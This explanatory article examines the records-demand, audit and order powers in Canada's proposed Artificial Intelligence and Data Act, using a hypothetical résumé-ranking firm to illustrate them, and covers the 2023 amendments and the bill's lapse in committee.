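# Ministerial powers to demand records and order AI audits in Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

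## What the bill required and who would have enforced it

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on artificial intelligence in private business. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which died in January 2025 without becoming law. Sections 13 to 15 of AIDA would have let the federal industry minister demand records from companies that build, supply or run AI systems. The minister could also have ordered a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the rules.

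An audit under AIDA would mainly have checked compliance with the duties in sections 6 to 12, but the bill itself specified little of what those duties required.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) had four parts. Part 1 was a new privacy statute for the private sector, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Part 2 created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties. Part 3 was AIDA, and Part 4 dealt with when the rest would take effect. AIDA was new, but according to Charland, Savoie and van den Berg's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022), the privacy parts carried over the content of Bill C-11, which the government had introduced in November 2020 and which lapsed when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

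A bill is divided into clauses, and each act inside it has its own numbered sections. Clause 2 of Bill C-27 contained the entire privacy act, and clause 39, the second-last in the bill, contained all 41 sections of AIDA.

### Whom AIDA covered

The bill defined an AI system broadly, as any technology that works at least partly on its own, processes data related to human activities using machine learning "or another technique", and generates content or makes decisions, recommendations or predictions.

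The duties applied to anyone who carried out a "regulated activity" in the course of international or interprovincial trade. There were two kinds of regulated activity. The first was handling data about human activities in order to design, develop or use an AI system. The second was designing or developing a system, making it available for use, or managing its operation. Anyone who did any of the things in the second group was "responsible" for the system, so several companies could have been responsible for the same one, such as its developer and the firm that ran it day to day.

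The Act would not have applied to businesses whose AI work stayed within a single province, or to federal government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Because this last exclusion attached to the product or service, a private contractor's system would also have been exempt if the military controlled it. The cabinet could have extended the same exclusion to other federal or provincial departments and agencies by regulation.

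### The duties in sections 6 to 12

AIDA reserved its heavier duties for companies responsible for high-impact systems. The 2022 text left the definition of that category to future regulations, while amendments the government proposed in 2023 would have defined it by a list of uses in a schedule. Three duties (sections 6, 7 and 10) applied more widely.

Section 6 dealt with anonymized data, meaning personal information altered so that nobody can identify the people in it. A business that processed such data, or made it available, in the course of a regulated activity would have had to establish measures for how it anonymized the data and how it used or managed the result. The privacy act in Part 1 would not have applied to anonymized information, as Charland and colleagues note, so section 6 covered data that the act left out. Section 6 would have applied whether or not the AI system was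 high-impact.

Section 7 would have required anyone responsible for an AI system to assess whether it was high-impact. The bill did not require anyone else to approve that assessment. A company that wrongly judged its system not to be high-impact would still have had the heavier duties, because they applied to any system that met the criteria. But the Minister would have had to discover the mistake before enforcing those duties, and the company would have had little reason to publish or report anything about the system.

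Section 8, the central provision, would have required a company responsible for a high-impact system to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from its use. "Harm" meant physical or psychological injury to individuals, damage to their property, or financial loss to them. It did not include injury to public institutions or to society at large. "Biased output" meant output that, without justification, treats a person adversely on a ground of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex or age. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect are to reduce a disadvantage that a group suffers on such a ground.

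An Ontario firm might, for example, have sold software for ranking job applicants to employers across Canada. If the regulations had made such software high-impact, section 8 would have required the firm to have a way of finding out whether the software marked down older applicants, and a way of correcting it. Section 9 would have required the firm to set up measures to monitor whether people were following the mitigation measures and whether those measures worked. A firm that wrote a sound policy but never checked its results would have breached section 9, even if it had met section 8.

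Section 10 required records, and it is the section on which the Minister's power to demand documents depended. It created two kinds:

- *General records*, under subsection 10(1), describe "in general terms" the measures that a company has established under sections 6, 8 and 9, and the reasons behind its assessment under section 7. Everyone carrying out a regulated activity would have had to keep whichever of these applied to them.
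- *Additional records*, under subsection 10(2), are any other records about the requirements of sections 6 to 9 that regulations might have obliged a company to keep.

Additional records would have been more detailed than general records. The Ontario firm could have satisfied subsection 10(1) with a short account of its approach to age bias. The test results themselves, or the details of the data behind the software, would have counted as additional records only if a regulation had called for them. The Minister could have demanded general records without giving any grounds, but could have demanded additional records only with reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could cause harm or biased output. Neither kind covered sections 11 and 12, so section 10 would not have obliged a company to record why it had decided against reporting a harm.

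Section 11 would have required companies to post plain-language descriptions of high-impact systems on a public website. A company that made a system available for use would have had to describe how it was meant to be used, what content, decisions, recommendations or predictions it was meant to produce, and what mitigation measures were in place. A company that managed a system's operation would have had to post a similar description of how it was actually used and what it actually produced. An auditor could then have compared the seller's description of the ranking software's intended use with the operator's description of its actual use.

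Section 12 would have required a company responsible for a high-impact system to notify the Minister "as soon as feasible" if use of the system resulted, or was likely to result, in material harm. Charland and colleagues point out that the bill did not define "material harm". Section 12 also did not mention biased output, so on a plain reading, a company that found its software discriminating would have had to report it only if the discrimination had caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

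### What the regulations would have had to settle

Almost every one of these duties includes the words "in accordance with the regulations", but no regulations were ever made. The Governor in Council (in practice, the federal cabinet) would have made some of them, and the Minister alone would have made others.

| Provision | Question for the regulations | Who would have answered it |
|---|---|---|
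| High-impact system (s. 5) | Which systems meet the criteria | Cabinet |
| Biased output (s. 5) | What counts as a justification for adverse treatment | Cabinet |
| Measures (ss. 6, 8, 9) | What a company's measures must look like | Cabinet |
| Assessment (s. 7) | How to carry it out | Cabinet |
| Records (s. 10) | Which records to keep | Minister |
| Public description (s. 11) | When and how to publish, and any extra content | Minister |
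| Notice of harm (s. 12) | What harm is "material" | Cabinet |
| Notice of harm (s. 12) | What the notice must contain | Minister |
| Audit (s. 15) | What qualifications an auditor needs | Cabinet |
| Administrative penalties (s. 29) | Which breaches attract them, and how much | Cabinet |

This is a serious gap for an auditor. Section 8 alone would have supported a finding that a company had no mitigation measures, but it offered almost no basis for judging whether existing measures were good enough, which is the harder and more useful question. The gap in section 10 was even wider. Until the Minister made regulations under subsection 10(2), there would have been no additional records for the Minister to demand under section 14.

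One argument for leaving details to regulations is that cabinet can change a regulation far faster than Parliament can change a statute, and AI was changing quickly. But this meant members of Parliament had to consider audit powers without knowing what an audit would measure.

Under AIDA, "the Minister" meant the Minister of Industry unless the cabinet designated someone else. The Minister heads Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that wrote AIDA and would have enforced it. The Minister could have appointed a senior ISED official as AI and Data Commissioner to help with enforcement, and could have delegated to the Commissioner any power except the power to make regulations.

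### From introduction to lapse

The government introduced AIDA as part of Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. In testimony in the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, said AIDA took industry, academics and civil society by surprise. There had been no public consultation, she said, though private discussions may have taken place. Generative AI reached the general public in November 2022, and in her view the bill was not prepared for it.

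ISED released a companion document explaining the bill on 13 March 2023, nine months after the bill itself, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023). The document set out AIDA's aims and scope and gave a timetable for the regulations, which had not yet been written. ISED promised to consult before writing them and again on a draft. According to The Logic's *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules*, ISED did not expect the rules to take effect before 2025, or two years after the bill passed.

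On 24 April 2023 the House of Commons referred the bill to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU). The House voted on AIDA separately from the bill's privacy parts, as the Speaker's statement in openparliament.ca's *Bill C-27 Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2023) shows. That autumn the committee pressed the government for the text of changes the government had said it was considering. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) supplied an overview on 3 October and the full wording of the AIDA amendments on 28 November. The amendments would have substantially altered AIDA, including its enforcement powers, but they were proposals for the committee to adopt or reject.

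The committee did neither. Its clause-by-clause review, the stage at which members vote on a bill's wording, began on 8 April 2024. According to the House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) for that day, members postponed clause 1 and the preamble and began with clause 2, the privacy act. They passed one amendment, by six votes to five. The chair said it was the first of 156 amendments on clause 2, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

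Nearly six months later, the committee was still on clause 2. The House of Commons minutes for 26 September 2024 record a debate on a change to an amendment that would have let the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties directly. The Minister had complained that the opposition was slowing the bill. In reply, Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, moved a motion accusing the Liberals of filibustering five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings, then withdrew it with unanimous consent.

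Three days earlier the committee had agreed to return to the bill on 21 October and to let no other study interrupt it, "unless otherwise determined by the committee". That qualification came from Perkins, according to the House of Commons minutes for 23 September. On 31 October, members were instead taking evidence on credit card practices, according to House of Commons minutes. The House of Commons' *Studies* page, which lists the committee's work, gives 26 September as the last meeting on Bill C-27 and lists no report on it. The committee had heard witnesses on AIDA, but it never reached clause 39 or voted on any part of AIDA or the 2023 amendments. The bill lapsed when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025.

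A revival looks unlikely. On 9 March 2026, Scassa told the next Parliament's Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which was opening a new study of AI, "The signals now seem clear that AIDA will not be resurrected." This is a scholar's reading of the government's behaviour and carries less weight than an announcement would, though Scassa follows the field closely and no member disputed it in the transcript of their exchange with her. She expected AI rules to arrive piecemeal, for instance through provisions on automated decisions in a future privacy bill. She added that Canada already has a good deal of AI regulation in existing laws and official guidance, but that many of the measures are voluntary and lack any mechanism for oversight or compliance.

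## How a records demand and an audit order would have worked

AIDA would have let the Minister issue orders ranging from a demand for records to a command to stop using a system. The 2022 text published by the House of Commons of Canada did not require officials to use these orders in sequence, so an official with strong evidence could have gone straight to an audit. Usually, though, the earlier orders would have produced the evidence for the later ones.

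| Section | What the Minister could order | Grounds required | Who could receive the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Hand over general records | None | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity |
| 14 | Hand over additional records about a high-impact system | Reasonable grounds to believe that its use could result in harm or biased output | Anyone who had to keep such records |
| 15 | Conduct an audit, or hire an independent auditor | Reasonable grounds to believe that the company had contravened sections 6 to 12 or a records order | The company under suspicion |
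| 16 | Fix problems | An audit report that refers to them | The audited company |
| 17 | Stop using or supplying a high-impact system | Reasonable grounds to believe that its use creates a serious risk of imminent harm | Anyone responsible for the system |
| 18 | Publish information | None | Anyone to whom sections 6 to 12, 15 or 16 applied |

The Ontario firm that ranks job applicants shows how these orders fit together. Suppose that its software reads résumés, that the firm has global revenue of $500 million a year, and that the software is high-impact. The last assumption is safe because *Gowling WLG Primer on AI Regulation in Canada* (Guilmain, Wagner and Antaki, 2024) lists recruitment and hiring among the uses that the 2023 amendments would have classed as high-impact.

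A rejected applicant in her late fifties writes to ISED that the software seems to turn down everyone her age. AIDA would have given her no right to an investigation. *Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a June 2022 commentary by the Canadian law firm BLG, notes that the Act created no new individual rights. But officials could still have acted on her letter.

### Demanding records

Under section 13, the Minister could have demanded general records as soon as the letter arrived, or without any letter, because the demand would have required no grounds. The Minister could also have sent the same demand to every résumé-ranking company in the country to compare them.

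Section 13 covered anyone carrying out a regulated activity, including a supplier of training data and a company that had decided its system was not high-impact. BLG describes the power more narrowly, as applying to those responsible for high-impact systems. Because the general records included a company's reasons for deciding whether its system was high-impact, section 13 was the Minister's most direct way of finding a company that had wrongly excused itself from the heavier duties.

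Under section 13, the Minister might have obtained only a short account of the Ontario firm's approach to age bias, which would have revealed little about whether the software marked down older applicants.

Section 14 would have let the Minister order the firm to provide the additional records, such as any test results it had to keep. The Minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that use of the system "could result in harm or biased output". The order could also have specified the form of the records, for example by requiring data files instead of printouts.

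The grounds for a section 14 order concerned risk rather than wrongdoing, so a company that had met all its duties could still have received one. The threshold was also low, because the word "could" meant the Minister had to believe only that a bad result was possible. BLG expected the criteria for high-impact systems to draw on the potential for harm or biased output. If they had, the facts that made a system high-impact would often have provided much of the justification for the demand.

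Sections 13 and 14 of the proposed Act set out separate powers. Charland and colleagues summarize both in a single sentence, which makes them look like one general power over all section 10 records.

### What counts as reasonable grounds

AIDA did not define "reasonable grounds to believe", but the phrase is common in Canadian law. For example, the Privacy Commissioner must meet the same threshold before auditing an organization under the existing federal privacy law for businesses.

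The Supreme Court of Canada explained the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" in *Mugesera* (2005), a case about a Rwandan politician whom the government wanted to remove from Canada over a speech inciting hatred and violence against Tutsi. Immigration law at the time excluded people if there were reasonable grounds to believe that they had committed a crime against humanity. The Court held that this standard requires more than mere suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities, the usual civil test of whether something is more likely than not. The belief must have an objective basis in "compelling and credible information".

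No court ever applied the test to AIDA, but the applicant's letter alone would probably have supported only a suspicion. Suppose instead that one of the firm's customers had submitted 2,000 pairs of résumés, with each pair identical except for the year of graduation, and the software had ranked the older candidate lower in most pairs. If the customer had sent those results to ISED, the Minister would probably have had good grounds for a section 14 order.

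The same results would not necessarily have justified an audit, because a company could meet all its duties under sections 6 to 12 and still sell a biased product. To order an audit, the Minister needed evidence of what the firm had done or failed to do, which the additional records might have supplied. If they showed no arrangement for checking whether the firm's age-bias correction worked, the Minister would have had reasonable grounds to believe that the firm had breached its monitoring duty in section 9.

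*Mugesera* would also have made the Minister's task harder, because the Court applied the lower standard only to questions of fact, such as what the politician had said and in what setting. Whether those facts amounted to a crime against humanity was a question of law, so reasonable grounds were not enough and the facts had to meet the legal definition. On the same approach, the Minister would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the Ontario firm never checked its correction, but that failure would have had to actually breach section 9.

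The case would have been harder if the firm had checked once a year and officials thought it should have checked every month. Whether the firm had complied would then have depended on regulations that nobody had written. Their absence would have hampered the Minister before any audit began, and the auditor afterwards.

### Ordering the audit

Section 15 required grounds to believe that a company "has contravened" the Act, so the Minister could not have ordered an audit merely because a future breach looked likely. Section 26, on sharing information with other regulators, also covered companies that were likely to contravene a law.

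An audit could follow either a breach of the duties in sections 6 to 12 or a failure to obey a records order under section 13 or 14. The second would have been far easier to establish, since the Minister would have had a copy of the order and would not have received the records. But section 15 limited the audit to "the possible contravention". Read literally, this meant that an audit based only on the firm's refusal to hand over records would have covered the refusal, not how the software treated older applicants. To get an audit of the software's safeguards, the Minister would probably have had to argue that the refusal, together with other evidence, pointed to a breach of section 8 or 9.

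The Minister could have ordered the firm either to conduct the audit itself or to engage an independent auditor. The bill contained no criteria for choosing between the two. The natural reading is that the choice belonged to the Minister. Maggie Arai, a policy researcher at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, described the power that way in an article that the MP Chandra Arya read to the House on 7 March 2023, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Under the second option, the firm would have hired the auditor, which would have created a conflict of interest. BLG paraphrases this option as an order to "permit third-party audits", which wrongly suggests an inspector sent in from outside.

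Anyone conducting the audit would have needed the qualifications that cabinet set by regulation. This applied to self-audits too, so the Ontario firm could not have assigned the audit to a manager who lacked them. The bill did not settle who could conduct an audit if cabinet had not set any qualifications.

An independent auditor would have had access to more information than the Minister. The firm would have had to give all the help the auditor reasonably required, "including by providing any records or other information specified by the auditor". The Minister could have demanded only the records that section 10 required companies to keep, but the auditor could also have asked for the résumés used to train the software, a sample of past rankings or an explanation of how it treats gaps in employment. The duty to assist applied only to independent audits, so in a self-audit the firm's managers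 would have decided what information the employees doing the audit received.

After the audit, the firm would have had to give the report to the Minister. Section 15 did not specify the report's contents or due date, though the order could presumably have set a date. The firm would have paid for the audit "in all cases", even if the auditor cleared the firm.

### What the Minister could do next

Suppose the auditor finds that the software infers age from graduation dates, and that the firm stopped testing for this after an update. Section 16 would have let the Minister order the firm to remove the dates and to test every three months. These measures would only have had to address "anything referred to in the audit report", so the Minister would not have had to prove a contravention first.

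That phrase would have let the Minister act on even a passing remark in the report. But the Minister could not have used section 16 to address a problem that the report left out, or against a company that had never been audited.

Under section 17, the Minister could have ordered anyone responsible for a high-impact system to stop using it or making it available. No audit was required, but the Minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that use of the system gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". The section also exempted the order from parts of the Statutory Instruments Act, so it would not have had to wait for the usual vetting and registration of federal regulations.

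Section 17, however, did not mention biased output. To stop the résumé software, the Minister would have had to show that the discrimination threatened imminent harm to individuals. Lost wages might have counted as harm, since AIDA's definition included economic loss, but it is less clear that they would have been a serious and imminent risk. The section seems better suited to cases such as a faulty system in an emergency room.

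Under section 18 the Minister could have made the firm publish information about its duties, the audit or the corrective measures, again without needing any grounds.

All these orders would have been binding under section 19, and section 20 would have let the Minister enforce them by filing a certified copy in the Federal Court. Once filed, an order would have been enforceable as an order of that court, without a judge having to approve it first. A person who disobeys a court order can be found in contempt and fined or imprisoned. AIDA provided no appeal against the Minister's orders, so a company that thought an order unjustified would have had to ask the Federal Court for judicial review.

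### Confidential business information

A company could not have refused a records order on the ground that the records contained trade secrets. AIDA would instead have protected those secrets by limiting what the Minister could do with them after receiving the records.

The bill protected business information if it was not public, the company had taken reasonable steps to keep it private, and its secrecy had economic value, so that disclosure would cause the company a material financial loss or give its competitors a material gain. The Ontario firm's formula for weighting skills and experience would almost certainly have met these conditions.

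Under sections 22 and 23, such information would have stayed confidential after the Minister obtained it. The Minister could have disclosed it to comply with a subpoena, warrant or court order, or passed it to an analyst working on enforcement. Section 26 would have let the Minister disclose it to certain other regulators if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the company had contravened, or was likely to contravene, a law they enforced. In the résumé case, the obvious recipient would have been the Canadian Human Rights Commission or a provincial counterpart. The recipient would have had to agree in writing to keep the information confidential, except as necessary to enforce its own law.

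Section 27 would have let the Minister publish information about a contravention if doing so was in the public interest and would encourage compliance. Section 28 would have let the Minister publish information about a dangerous system, without the company's consent and without warning it, if publication was essential to prevent imminent harm. Sections 18, 27 and 28 would not have allowed the publication of confidential business information.

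BLG attributes this caution to the risk that explaining how an AI system works will give away trade secrets, and adds that secrecy makes systems harder for fraudsters to exploit. Both concerns are fair, but the definition was loose enough to invite abuse. Releasing an unpublished finding that software marks down older applicants could also cost a company a good deal of money, so the Ontario firm could have argued that the finding was confidential business information. AIDA had no exception for cases in which the public interest outweighed the company's.

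### Fines and penalties

AIDA provided for two kinds of sanction, prosecution and administrative penalties, and the government could not have used both for the same act.

Subsection 30(1) made it an offence to contravene any of sections 6 to 12. Subsection 30(2) made it an offence for anyone carrying out a regulated activity to obstruct the Minister, someone acting for the Minister, or an independent auditor, or to give them false or misleading information. Subsection 30(2) did not mention internal auditors, so if the Ontario firm's engineers had lied to a colleague conducting a self-audit, the firm would have risked an offence under that subsection only once the false information reached the Minister in the report.

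A company convicted on indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue in the financial year before sentencing, whichever was greater. On summary conviction, a simpler procedure, the limits were $5 million and 2%.

| Global revenue | Maximum on indictment | Maximum on summary conviction |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million (fixed sum) | $5 million (fixed sum) |
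| $300 million | $10 million (fixed sum) | $6 million (2%) |
| $500 million | $15 million (3%) | $10 million (2%) |
| $2 billion | $60 million (3%) | $40 million (2%) |

The Ontario firm would have faced a fine of at most $15 million on indictment or $10 million on summary conviction. The percentage exceeded the fixed sum once revenue passed about $333 million on indictment or $250 million on summary conviction. Below those points, the maximum fine was a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. A company with $100 million in revenue, for example, could have been fined up to $10 million on indictment, a tenth of its revenue. A court could have imposed much less.

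Under section 30, individuals would have faced a fine at the court's discretion on indictment, or up to $50,000 on summary conviction, but not imprisonment. AIDA's higher fines and prison terms were for separate offences in sections 38 and 39, such as knowingly using illegally obtained personal information to build an AI system.

A company could have avoided conviction by showing that it exercised due diligence to prevent the offence. Prosecutors could have proved the company's offence by showing that an employee committed it, unless the company showed that the employee did so without its knowledge or consent. If an engineer had given the independent auditor invented test results, the company would have had to establish one of these defences to avoid conviction.

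Under section 29, cabinet would have decided which breaches attracted administrative penalties, the amounts, whether each violation was minor, serious or very serious, and how a company could contest it. Its regulations could also have treated each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. BLG points out that nothing in the bill prevented the AI and Data Commissioner from receiving the power to impose these penalties directly. Until cabinet made these regulations, there would have been no administrative penalties, and the government would have had to prosecute to punish even a minor lapse in record-keeping.

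Oddly, section 30 did not make it an offence to disobey the Minister's orders, since the duty to comply was in section 19 and subsection 30(1) covered only breaches of sections 6 to 12. The commentary supports this reading. Charland and colleagues and BLG both describe the section 30 offences as breaches of sections 6 to 12 and obstructing or misleading officials or auditors, without mentioning disobedience. Guilmain and colleagues, writing about the amended version, likewise pair the duty to obey an order with filing the order in the Federal Court.

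If the Ontario firm had ignored an audit order, the Minister's surest response would have been to file the order in court and seek a finding of contempt. Cabinet could also have made disobedience subject to an administrative penalty, because section 29 allowed it to designate any provision in that part of the Act, including section 19. A prosecutor might also have argued that refusing to comply obstructed the Minister, which would have exposed the firm to the $15 million maximum. The bill did not define obstruction, so the courts would have had to decide whether doing nothing qualified.

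## What the orders could not reach, and the stronger powers proposed later

The 2022 text of AIDA did not entitle officials to see the Ontario firm's software running. It gave the Minister no power to conduct an audit, enter an office, copy data or test a system. The government proposed all of these powers in its 2023 amendments.

### Where the 2022 powers stopped

The Minister would have depended on records that companies wrote about themselves, and could not have used sections 13 and 14 to demand a new explanation or test. If the Ontario firm had checked its software for age bias on only 50 résumés and recorded this accurately, the record would have been nearly useless, but the Minister could not have ordered a larger test without first ordering an audit.

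The Minister would also have had no power to question the firm's engineers. Section 34 would have let the Minister designate analysts to help with enforcement. They could have studied information the Minister already held, but the section gave them no power to collect more.

An audit order also required a past contravention. If the firm had told its customers that it would stop monitoring its age-bias correction the following month, the Minister could not have ordered an audit until it stopped.

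The powers were weakest at the start of an investigation, when officials would have known least. With evidence of wrongdoing, the Minister could have learned through an independent auditor much of what an inspector would have found, and police could have sought a search warrant, because breaching sections 6 to 12 was an offence. But the Minister had few sources of such evidence beyond the company's own records and tips from outsiders, such as the customer who submitted 2,000 pairs of résumés.

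### The Privacy Commissioner's audit power in the same bill

Part 1 of Bill C-27, the proposed privacy act, would have given the Privacy Commissioner much more power. Under section 97, after giving reasonable notice, the Commissioner could have audited how an organization managed personal information if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it "has contravened, is contravening or is likely to contravene" its duties. The Commissioner would also have written the audit report, under section 98.

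Section 99 would have let the Commissioner, during an audit, summon witnesses and make them testify under oath, as a superior court can, and order an organization not to destroy relevant information. It would also have let the Commissioner enter any premises except a home at a reasonable time, speak privately with anyone there, and copy relevant records. Under section 100, the Commissioner could have delegated these powers to staff.

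The Minister would have had an advantage over the Privacy Commissioner in being able to go straight from an AIDA audit report to an order under section 16. A privacy audit would have ended in recommendations, and the Commissioner would have needed a separate inquiry to make a final binding order. A privacy audit also would not have filled the gap in the résumé case, because it would have examined how the firm handled applicants' personal information, not whether the rankings were biased. But the comparison shows that the government was willing to put inspection powers in a law for private business, and had left them out of AIDA.

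### What the 2023 amendments added

The amendments would have moved the powers in sections 13 to 15 from the Minister to the AI and Data Commissioner. They would also have strengthened those powers so that the Commissioner could "effectively investigate potential contraventions", according to a guide to the amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

| | Minister, AIDA (2022) | Privacy Commissioner, Part 1 (2022) | AI and Data Commissioner, AIDA (2023 amendments) |
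|---|---|---|---|
| Breach that could trigger an audit | Past | Past, current or likely | Past or likely |
| Conduct the audit directly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test an AI system | No | No express power | Yes |
| Question people under oath | No | Yes | No |
| Binding order to fix problems | Yes, after an audit | Yes, after an inquiry | By the Minister, after an audit |

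Amended section 15 kept the self-audit and the independent audit, added an audit by the Commissioner, and widened the grounds for an audit. The Commissioner could have acted on a past or likely breach of sections 6 to 12, of the regulations, or of an order under section 13, 14, 16 or 18. The list omitted section 17, so ignoring an order to shut down a dangerous system would not in itself have been grounds for an audit.

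To conduct an audit, the Commissioner could have entered any place other than a home, examined anything there, used the computers, copied data and taken things away to examine. The Commissioner could also have tested any AI system or machine learning model, or had someone else test it, and ordered the company to provide specified information. Section 15.2 confirmed that the company would have had to hand over information even if it was personal or commercially confidential.

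Logging in to a company's computers remotely would have counted as entry. If the place was not open to the public, the Commissioner could have logged in only with the knowledge of its owner or the person in charge, and only for as long as the audit required. The text did not require that person's consent or mention a warrant for in-person or remote entry.

The company would still have paid for a self-audit or an independent audit. The amendments did not require it to pay for an audit by the Commissioner, so the government would have paid for that one. The Commissioner would have had to give the company a copy of the report.

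One change might have left independent auditors slightly worse off. The 2022 text required a company to provide any records the auditor specified. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a line-by-line comparison of the two versions by lawyers, shows those words struck out. The company still had a general duty to give all reasonable assistance, which now covered every kind of audit, including a self-audit. An auditor could have argued that assistance includes records, but a reluctant company would have had more room to dispute that.

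The proposed changes to section 16 would have let the Minister order measures to bring a company into compliance or remedy a contravention, whether or not the audit report had mentioned the problem. A remark in the report about a lawful but unwise practice would no longer have justified an order. If no measure could have achieved compliance, the Minister could have ordered the company to stop supplying or operating the system.

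### Fewer records available without an audit

The 2022 text left all detailed record-keeping requirements to regulations. The amended text itself would have required companies to keep records showing that they had met most of their duties. Developers of models and systems would also have had to keep records of the data and processes they used.

But the Commissioner would have had less access to such records outside an audit. Under amended section 13, the Commissioner could have demanded only the accountability framework, a document that section 12 would have required from anyone who supplied or operated a high-impact or general-purpose system. (A general-purpose system is designed for use in many fields, such as a large language model that can draft contracts and write software.) The framework would have described staff roles, training, and policies for managing risk and data. The Commissioner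 would not have needed any grounds to demand it, and could have recommended corrections.

The Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada guide describes this as an ability to inspect how organizations comply. That overstates the power, since a framework sets out what a company intends to do and contains little evidence of what it has done. Section 13 would also have applied to fewer companies than in the 2022 text, where it covered everyone carrying out a regulated activity. A firm that only developed models for others to build into high-impact systems would not have needed a framework.

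The amendments would have given section 14 a new purpose. The Commissioner could have required a company to say whether it considered its system high-impact or general-purpose, and to provide any information relevant to that question. The Commissioner would then have had to tell the company in writing, with reasons, whether the classification was right, a check the 2022 text did not require.

The amendments would have removed the original section 14, which would have let the Minister demand additional records about a risky system even from a law-abiding company. Most such records would then have been available only during an audit, which required a past or likely contravention. The Commissioner would therefore have had less access to evidence about a company that met its duties but sold a biased product.

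The loss was probably modest, because regulations under the 2022 text might never have required useful additional records, and a likely contravention would have been easier to show than a past one. But the government could have avoided the loss by letting the Commissioner demand the new compliance records at any time.

### Outside assessment before release

Paragraph 7(1)(i) of the amendments would also have required anyone releasing a general-purpose system for the first time to have a qualified third party assess whether it met the other requirements in subsection 7(1), even if no one suspected a violation. Those requirements included assessing foreseeable harms, testing the measures meant to reduce them, and making best efforts to ensure that the public could identify AI-generated content.

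This assessment was the only audit-like requirement in the amendments that would have applied routinely before a product reached customers. Regulations would have set the assessor's qualifications and method. However, the list of records in subsection 7(2) did not expressly include the assessment, and section 7 did not require the company to send it to the Commissioner. Unless regulations had added those duties, the Commissioner might have had to audit the company to see the result.

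Section 10, which set out the equivalent duties for high-impact systems, did not require an outside assessment, so the Ontario firm could have released its software without one. If the firm had built the software on another company's language model, and that model was a general-purpose system, the other company would have needed an outside assessment of the model. But the assessor would not necessarily have examined how the model ranks older applicants.

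### The résumé software under the amended text

After receiving the rejected applicant's letter, the Commissioner could have demanded the firm's accountability framework and its view of whether the software was high-impact. The firm could have easily answered the second demand, because hiring was on the list of high-impact uses.

The customer's 2,000 pairs of résumés would no longer have been enough to obtain additional records, because the Commissioner would have needed to connect them to a breach. Section 10 required the firm to test its mitigation measures before releasing the software. An age-bias correction that failed in most pairs would have been some evidence that the firm had skipped the tests, but not conclusive evidence, because the section did not state what results the tests had to show.

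The power to act on a likely breach would have mattered most when the firm updated the software. Section 10.2 treated a changed system as a new one if the change could make the mitigation measures less effective, so the firm would have had to repeat the tests before release. If the firm had announced such an update for the following month and its framework showed no plan to test it, the Commissioner could have begun an audit immediately, before the software rejected anyone else.

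During the audit, officials could have copied the training data and run their own paired test instead of relying on the firm's account of its tests. They could have submitted 20,000 pairs of résumés rather than 2,000, changing only the graduation year in some and removing it from others, to find out whether the software was inferring age from something else.

If they had confirmed the bias and found a breach, the Minister could have ordered the firm to correct it. If the firm had been unable to comply with the Act, the Minister could have used section 16 to order it to withdraw the software, without having to show a risk of imminent harm.

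### Objections from business

AI Governance and Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024), a brief to the INDU committee, called the amendments "a significant improvement" but asked for five further changes. Companies and industry groups complained about how many systems the rules would cover.

Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, objected that any AI involved in any part of employment would be high-impact, even if a person made the final decision. This objection is reasonable for a tool that only schedules interviews, but less persuasive for the résumé software, because a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 500 applications never considers the people the software ranked lower.

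The Canadian Bankers Association similarly noted that some uses would be far less risky than others in the same class. The amendments would have allowed different regulations for different categories of system, but the association complained that the text did not explain what a category was, and asked for a definition.

One witness objected to the committee that businesses, including small ones, would have to attend to "resource-intensive assessment and third party audits" even for low-risk general-purpose systems, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Paragraph 7(1)(i) supports this objection because it made no exception for low-risk systems or small firms. Regulations could have simplified the assessment for some systems, but the paragraph would still have required one. The objection is weaker against audits under section 15, which required evidence of a past or likely breach.

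These complaints about scope also matter for the inspection powers, because the supplier of any system classed as high-impact would have had a long list of duties. A likely breach of any of them, even a record-keeping duty, could have justified entry to the supplier's offices. The amendments would have required the Commissioner to consider the nature and size of businesses, which would have encouraged restraint without limiting the power.

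A company would also have had grounds to object to how officials could enter. The privacy act in the same bill required reasonable notice of an audit and entry at a reasonable time, but amended section 15 required neither of these, nor a judge's approval. Because the same breach could have led to prosecution, a company might have argued that such a search violated its constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

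The amendments would also have weakened confidentiality protections by letting the Commissioner share a company's secrets with another regulator if they might be relevant to that regulator's work. They dropped the 2022 requirements for a suspected or likely breach of law and a written promise of confidentiality. A company that let officials copy its model would therefore have had to trust several agencies with it. Testing the software on the company's premises would have reduced that risk, but the amendments left the choice to the Commissioner.

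### Inspection powers in Bill C-34

The government has since proposed inspection powers for a different part of the technology industry. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on 10 June, would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services, AI chatbots and certain other online services.

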